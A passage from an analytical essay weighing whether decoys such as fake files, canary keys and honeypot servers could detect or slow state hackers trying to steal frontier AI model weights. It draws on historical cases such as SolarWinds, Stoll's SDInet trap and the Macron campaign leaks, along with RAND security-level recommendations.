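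A state operator may have a similarly direct way to reach a machine that loads model weights. Nevo tells Rodriguez and Harris that machine learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure", partly because companies rush to market and partly because their training software depends on a huge amount of other software. He adds that the built-in software on AI chips usually goes unaudited. States also have an unusually good supply of flaws that software makers don't know about. According to Nevo, China requires researchers and organisations with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its own hackers.

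One reply is to put decoys on routes that a thief has to take. This is hard when the thief already controls a machine that loads the weights, but they still have to get the files out. If the developer limits outgoing data as strictly as RAND recommends, even a thief who knows exactly where the weights are must look for a way around the limit. The developer could plant a fake file-transfer server that appears to be exempt from the limit, along with a credential for it, and watch for anyone who tries to use them. The server must not have a real connection to the outside, or the thief could use it to send the weights out. This decoy could catch a thief who never had to search for the weights, but not one who carries them out on a hard drive or finds a real exit first. There seems to be no public test of the idea.

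The developer can also monitor the real files. The State Department discovered the 2023 theft through an alert its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which flagged unusual access to real mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The spies had been reading email for about a month when the department discovered the theft. A month would be far too long for weights, but the case shows that an alert on real data can catch a thief whom decoys would miss.

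The sceptics are right that decoys alone are a poor defence against an operator who reaches the right machine, but that does not mean most state operators will start on that machine. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often they could do so.

### What caution costs

The most capable class of attacker that RAND describes can assign 1,000 people and a billion dollars to a single operation and continue it for years. A sceptic can reasonably say that being careful would take only a small share of those resources.

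Intruders who try to avoid traps give up useful methods as well as time. Someone who expects canary keys can't safely test a key to see what it opens, and someone who expects decoy machines can't safely scan the network. After the NSA's red team had read the decoys' manual, it avoided alerts only by using slower, older methods and sending nothing over the network. An operator with many other ways in can accept these limits, but one with a single foothold may have no remaining method that reaches the weights.

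Whether the delay matters depends on how likely the defenders are to find the intruder by other means. For example, a fast operation that takes 30 days, with a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, has a 74 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. A careful operation that takes 300 days at the same daily risk has only a 5 percent chance. But if caution cuts the daily risk to 0.1 percent, the chance returns to 74 percent. Caution therefore reduces the operator's chance of finishing unnoticed only if it lengthens the operation by a larger factor than it cuts the daily risk.

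The SolarWinds campaign suggests that skilled operators can hide very well. Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates, and the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. If the risk of discovery had been 1 percent per day, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than 2 percent, so the true daily risk was probably much lower.

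Delay may hurt an attacker more in AI theft than in ordinary espionage. A state that wants to compete with the leading developers loses some of the benefit if it steals a model just before a better one appears, although Nevo thinks a theft could still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Delay matters much less to an attacker who wants help with something terrible, since a model that can give that help today can still give it next year. A careful intruder also has to get through more password changes, software updates and machine replacements, any of which could end their access.

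### State-linked operators who touched decoys

Several people working for states, or selling to them, have fallen for decoys. The best-known case began in August 1986, when Clifford Stoll noticed an intruder on the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll's 1988 article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how the intruder searched for military information. In early 1987 Stoll used this interest to set a trap, writing files about an invented project called SDInet, a name that suggested the US missile-defence programme. The intruder spent so long reading them that telephone engineers were able to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany.

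One of the files invited readers to write in for more documents. About three months later, a man in Pittsburgh sent a letter asking for documents that Stoll had made up. Someone had evidently passed on the file's contents. The intruder, Markus Hess, belonged to a group that sold material to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and a German court convicted him of espionage in 1990. Stoll had already been watching Hess for months, so the files helped to delay and identify him rather than detect him.

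The Chinese group APT1 appears to have broken into a decoy from outside. Kyle Wilhoit, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, had built a fake control system for a small American town's water plant. In December 2012 someone got into it by sending a Word document containing hidden malware. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2013 that Wilhoit had linked the attack to APT1 through the malware and other traits. The security company Mandiant had connected that group to a unit of the Chinese army earlier the same year. Wilhoit's attribution seems plausible, but it rests largely on his own analysis.

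In 2017, Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign used decoys against people trying to steal its emails. Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the campaign's digital operations, told *The New York Times* that his team had filled many fake accounts with fake content so that the attackers would have to check what was real. The attackers still published a large collection of campaign emails two days before the final vote. "We just slowed them down," Mahjoubi said. A 2020 US indictment blamed officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and France publicly blamed the GRU in 2025. The claim about the decoys comes from the campaign itself, and nobody has published a measurement of how much time the attackers lost.

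The decoys may also have helped the Macron campaign after the theft, because it could tell the public that the leak mixed real documents with fakes. Fake weights offer no such benefit, because a thief can run a stolen model and see whether it works.

In December 2025, researchers from BCA LTD, NorthScan and ANY.RUN published recordings of North Korean remote workers using decoy computers. North Korea earns money by placing such workers at foreign companies under false identities. One of the researchers posed as an American developer willing to rent out his identity and laptop, but gave the workers access to monitored virtual machines made to look like ordinary computers in use. The workers inspected the machines by running commands, but their checks were not thorough enough to reveal the decoys, and they carried on. However, they seem to have been checking whether the computers were usable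 rather than looking for a trap.

A more skilled group may have been fooled too. In 2024 *BleepingComputer* reported on a talk by Ross Bevington of Microsoft, who described entering login details for fake company accounts into phishing websites, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. Microsoft then watched what the thieves did with them. The groups it could identify reportedly included Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign. *BleepingComputer* did not report what the group did in the fake accounts or how soon it noticed they were fake. This is perhaps the best public evidence that even a leading state group sometimes interacts with a decoy, but it rests on a single sentence in a news report about a talk.

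### Malware that checks its surroundings

In other cases, state hackers took precautions against running their malware in the wrong place. The SolarWinds backdoor, known as SUNBURST, did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. According to a December 2020 analysis by FireEye, the security company that discovered the campaign, the backdoor then compared the programs on the machine with lists of security tools. It also checked whether the computer belonged to a company network, and stopped if the network's name suggested a test system or SolarWinds itself.

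The operators then chose their victims by hand. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the operators installed further malware at only about 200 of the 18,000 organisations, and that a person controlled each of those attacks. At the other organisations, a decoy that raised no alarm would not have been evidence that the network was clean.

Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky described in 2012 and linked to state-sponsored malware, had an encrypted part whose key depended on the names of particular files and folders on the intended victim's computer. That part could not run on any other machine, so a decoy would not have revealed what it did, and Kaspersky's researchers couldn't decrypt it to find out.

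These precautions mainly protect malware from researchers' test machines and don't show whether a file on a real company server is genuine. A fake server that isn't part of the company's network might fail SUNBURST's checks, but a decoy checkpoint on a real storage server should pass them. A developer worried about this kind of operator therefore seems better off planting fake files on real systems than setting up fake systems.

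Even the careful SolarWinds operators eventually did something that defenders noticed. FireEye began to investigate when its staff saw that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, which would have let the intruders pass the company's login checks as that employee. FireEye caught them through an ordinary alert about a step they chose to take, and a well-placed decoy would work the same way. This is encouraging, but the operators had been inside their victims' networks for months by then.

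### What the record can support

Published cases show that some state operators touch decoys, but they give little indication of what share do. An operator who recognises a decoy and avoids it leaves nothing to report, and victims seldom publish the cases in which an operator touches one. If 100 state operations entered networks containing decoys, the public might hear of five cases whether five operators had touched a decoy or 95 had.

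Secrecy can also make decoys look less effective than they are. An agency that catches a foreign spy with a decoy has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would help the spy's colleagues avoid the same trap. An AI developer that caught a state operator with fake weights might make the same choice. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the number of published cases is a very poor guide to the catch rate.

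The operators in these cases also differ a great deal from the team that a state would presumably send after frontier weights:

| Case | Operator | How they met the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| SDInet, 1987 | freelance hacker whose group sold to the KGB | exploring a computer he had already broken into |
| Water plant, 2012 | military-linked group with a reputation for carelessness | attacked a fake target from the internet |
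| Macron campaign, 2017 | military intelligence | targeted the campaign's email accounts |
| Fake laptops, 2025 | remote workers earning money for the state | accepted computers offered to them |
| Microsoft's fake accounts, reported 2024 | leading foreign intelligence group | used login details fed to phishing sites |

Only Hess was exploring a system he had already broken into, and that was almost forty years ago. The others attacked a target from outside or accepted something a defender had offered. A decoy checkpoint works only if an intruder searching inside a company's network opens a decoy stored near the real target, and there seems to be no public case of a modern state operator doing that. None of the cases involved model weights.

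SUNBURST and Gauss show that state hackers try to avoid analysts' machines, but neither case shows an operator recognising a decoy file and leaving it alone. Sceptics who argue that state operators would avoid the traps rely mostly on what such operators could do. This is a plausible inference, because these operators have shown great care in other ways.

### What experts have said

Named experts have said very little in public about decoys against top state attackers. RAND notes that many experts doubt honeypots, but it does not name them or single out state attackers. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the top levels of security. Some thought that the measures for RAND's third level would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND found more agreement about which measures belong at each level than about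 which ones contribute most to security, so its request for better honeypots at the fourth level does not mean that they matter much there.

Nevo and Bradley, who co-wrote that study, also worked with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights. The report recommends canary traps, which it also calls "deliberate misinformation", at the security level meant to counter standard state operations. RAND evidently still sees some use for planted material against states, but canary traps trace leaks and don't depend on a careful operator opening a decoy file.

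People planning defences against the most capable states mostly discuss measures other than traps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a non-profit task force, contains draft requirements for RAND's fifth security level. They would keep weights on a network with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data can leave the protected area. They also include monitoring and incident response, but the physical limit is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

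The draft adapts a US government catalogue of security controls that includes one for decoys, but its section on protecting systems and communications, where that control would normally appear, does not include it. This is weak evidence against decoys, because the draft states that many measures beyond its own are necessary, and it concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as measures for buildings and chips, while a developer can plant a decoy in an afternoon.

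No security chief at an AI developer seems to have said publicly, under their own name, whether fake weights would fool a state team. Thiergart and colleagues thank Joyce and security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but say that those thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. Anthropic lists honeypots among the defences in a security standard, but the standard's scope excludes state programmes that target the company specifically. NVIDIA favours canary models, but its worked example involves a badly configured private repository, not an intelligence service.

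Joyce's 2016 talk comes closest to an informed view from the attacking side. He said that a defender who records all network traffic and has someone look at it is a nightmare for his teams. This supports good monitoring, which decoys can make easier, rather than decoys themselves. Ferguson-Walter, also of the NSA, is much more positive about decoys, but her evidence comes from professional testers.

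A developer could get better advice privately. RAND recommends that at the fourth level at least ten members of the security team have hands-on experience with capable state hackers, including on the attacking side. It also recommends outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. The developer could tell these testers that decoys exist, give them months rather than days, and ask them to take the weights without touching a decoy. If they succeeded through a machine that serves the model, the developer would know not to spend more on decoy files.

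### Stopping, detecting and slowing

Much of the disagreement about decoys comes from confusing the claims that a decoy might stop a state operator, detect one or slow one down. The evidence for each claim is different.

There is almost no evidence that decoys stop state operators. A decoy stops a theft only if someone responds to its alarm in time, or if the operator takes the fake files and leaves satisfied. RAND wants four independent layers of security at its fourth level and eight at its fifth, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A decoy checkpoint could not count as one of these layers, because if everything else has failed, the thief can copy the real weights before anyone responds to the alarm.

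The evidence for detection is better but still thin. Decoys have caught or exposed some state-linked operators, and even careful groups take steps that a defender can trap, such as testing credentials and moving between machines. Whether an operator touches a trap depends mainly on how much they still have to find out after they get in. A developer can leave them more to find out by limiting what each account and machine reveals about where the weights are.

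The most direct evidence is that traps slow state operators down. Mahjoubi claimed only this effect for the Macron campaign, and the NSA's red team had to change its methods to avoid alerts. But a delay protects the weights only if the developer uses it to find the intruder, or the intruder runs out of time. If the operator can wait for years, traps alone may only postpone the theft by a few months, so the developer also needs regular searches that don't depend on an intruder touching a decoy.
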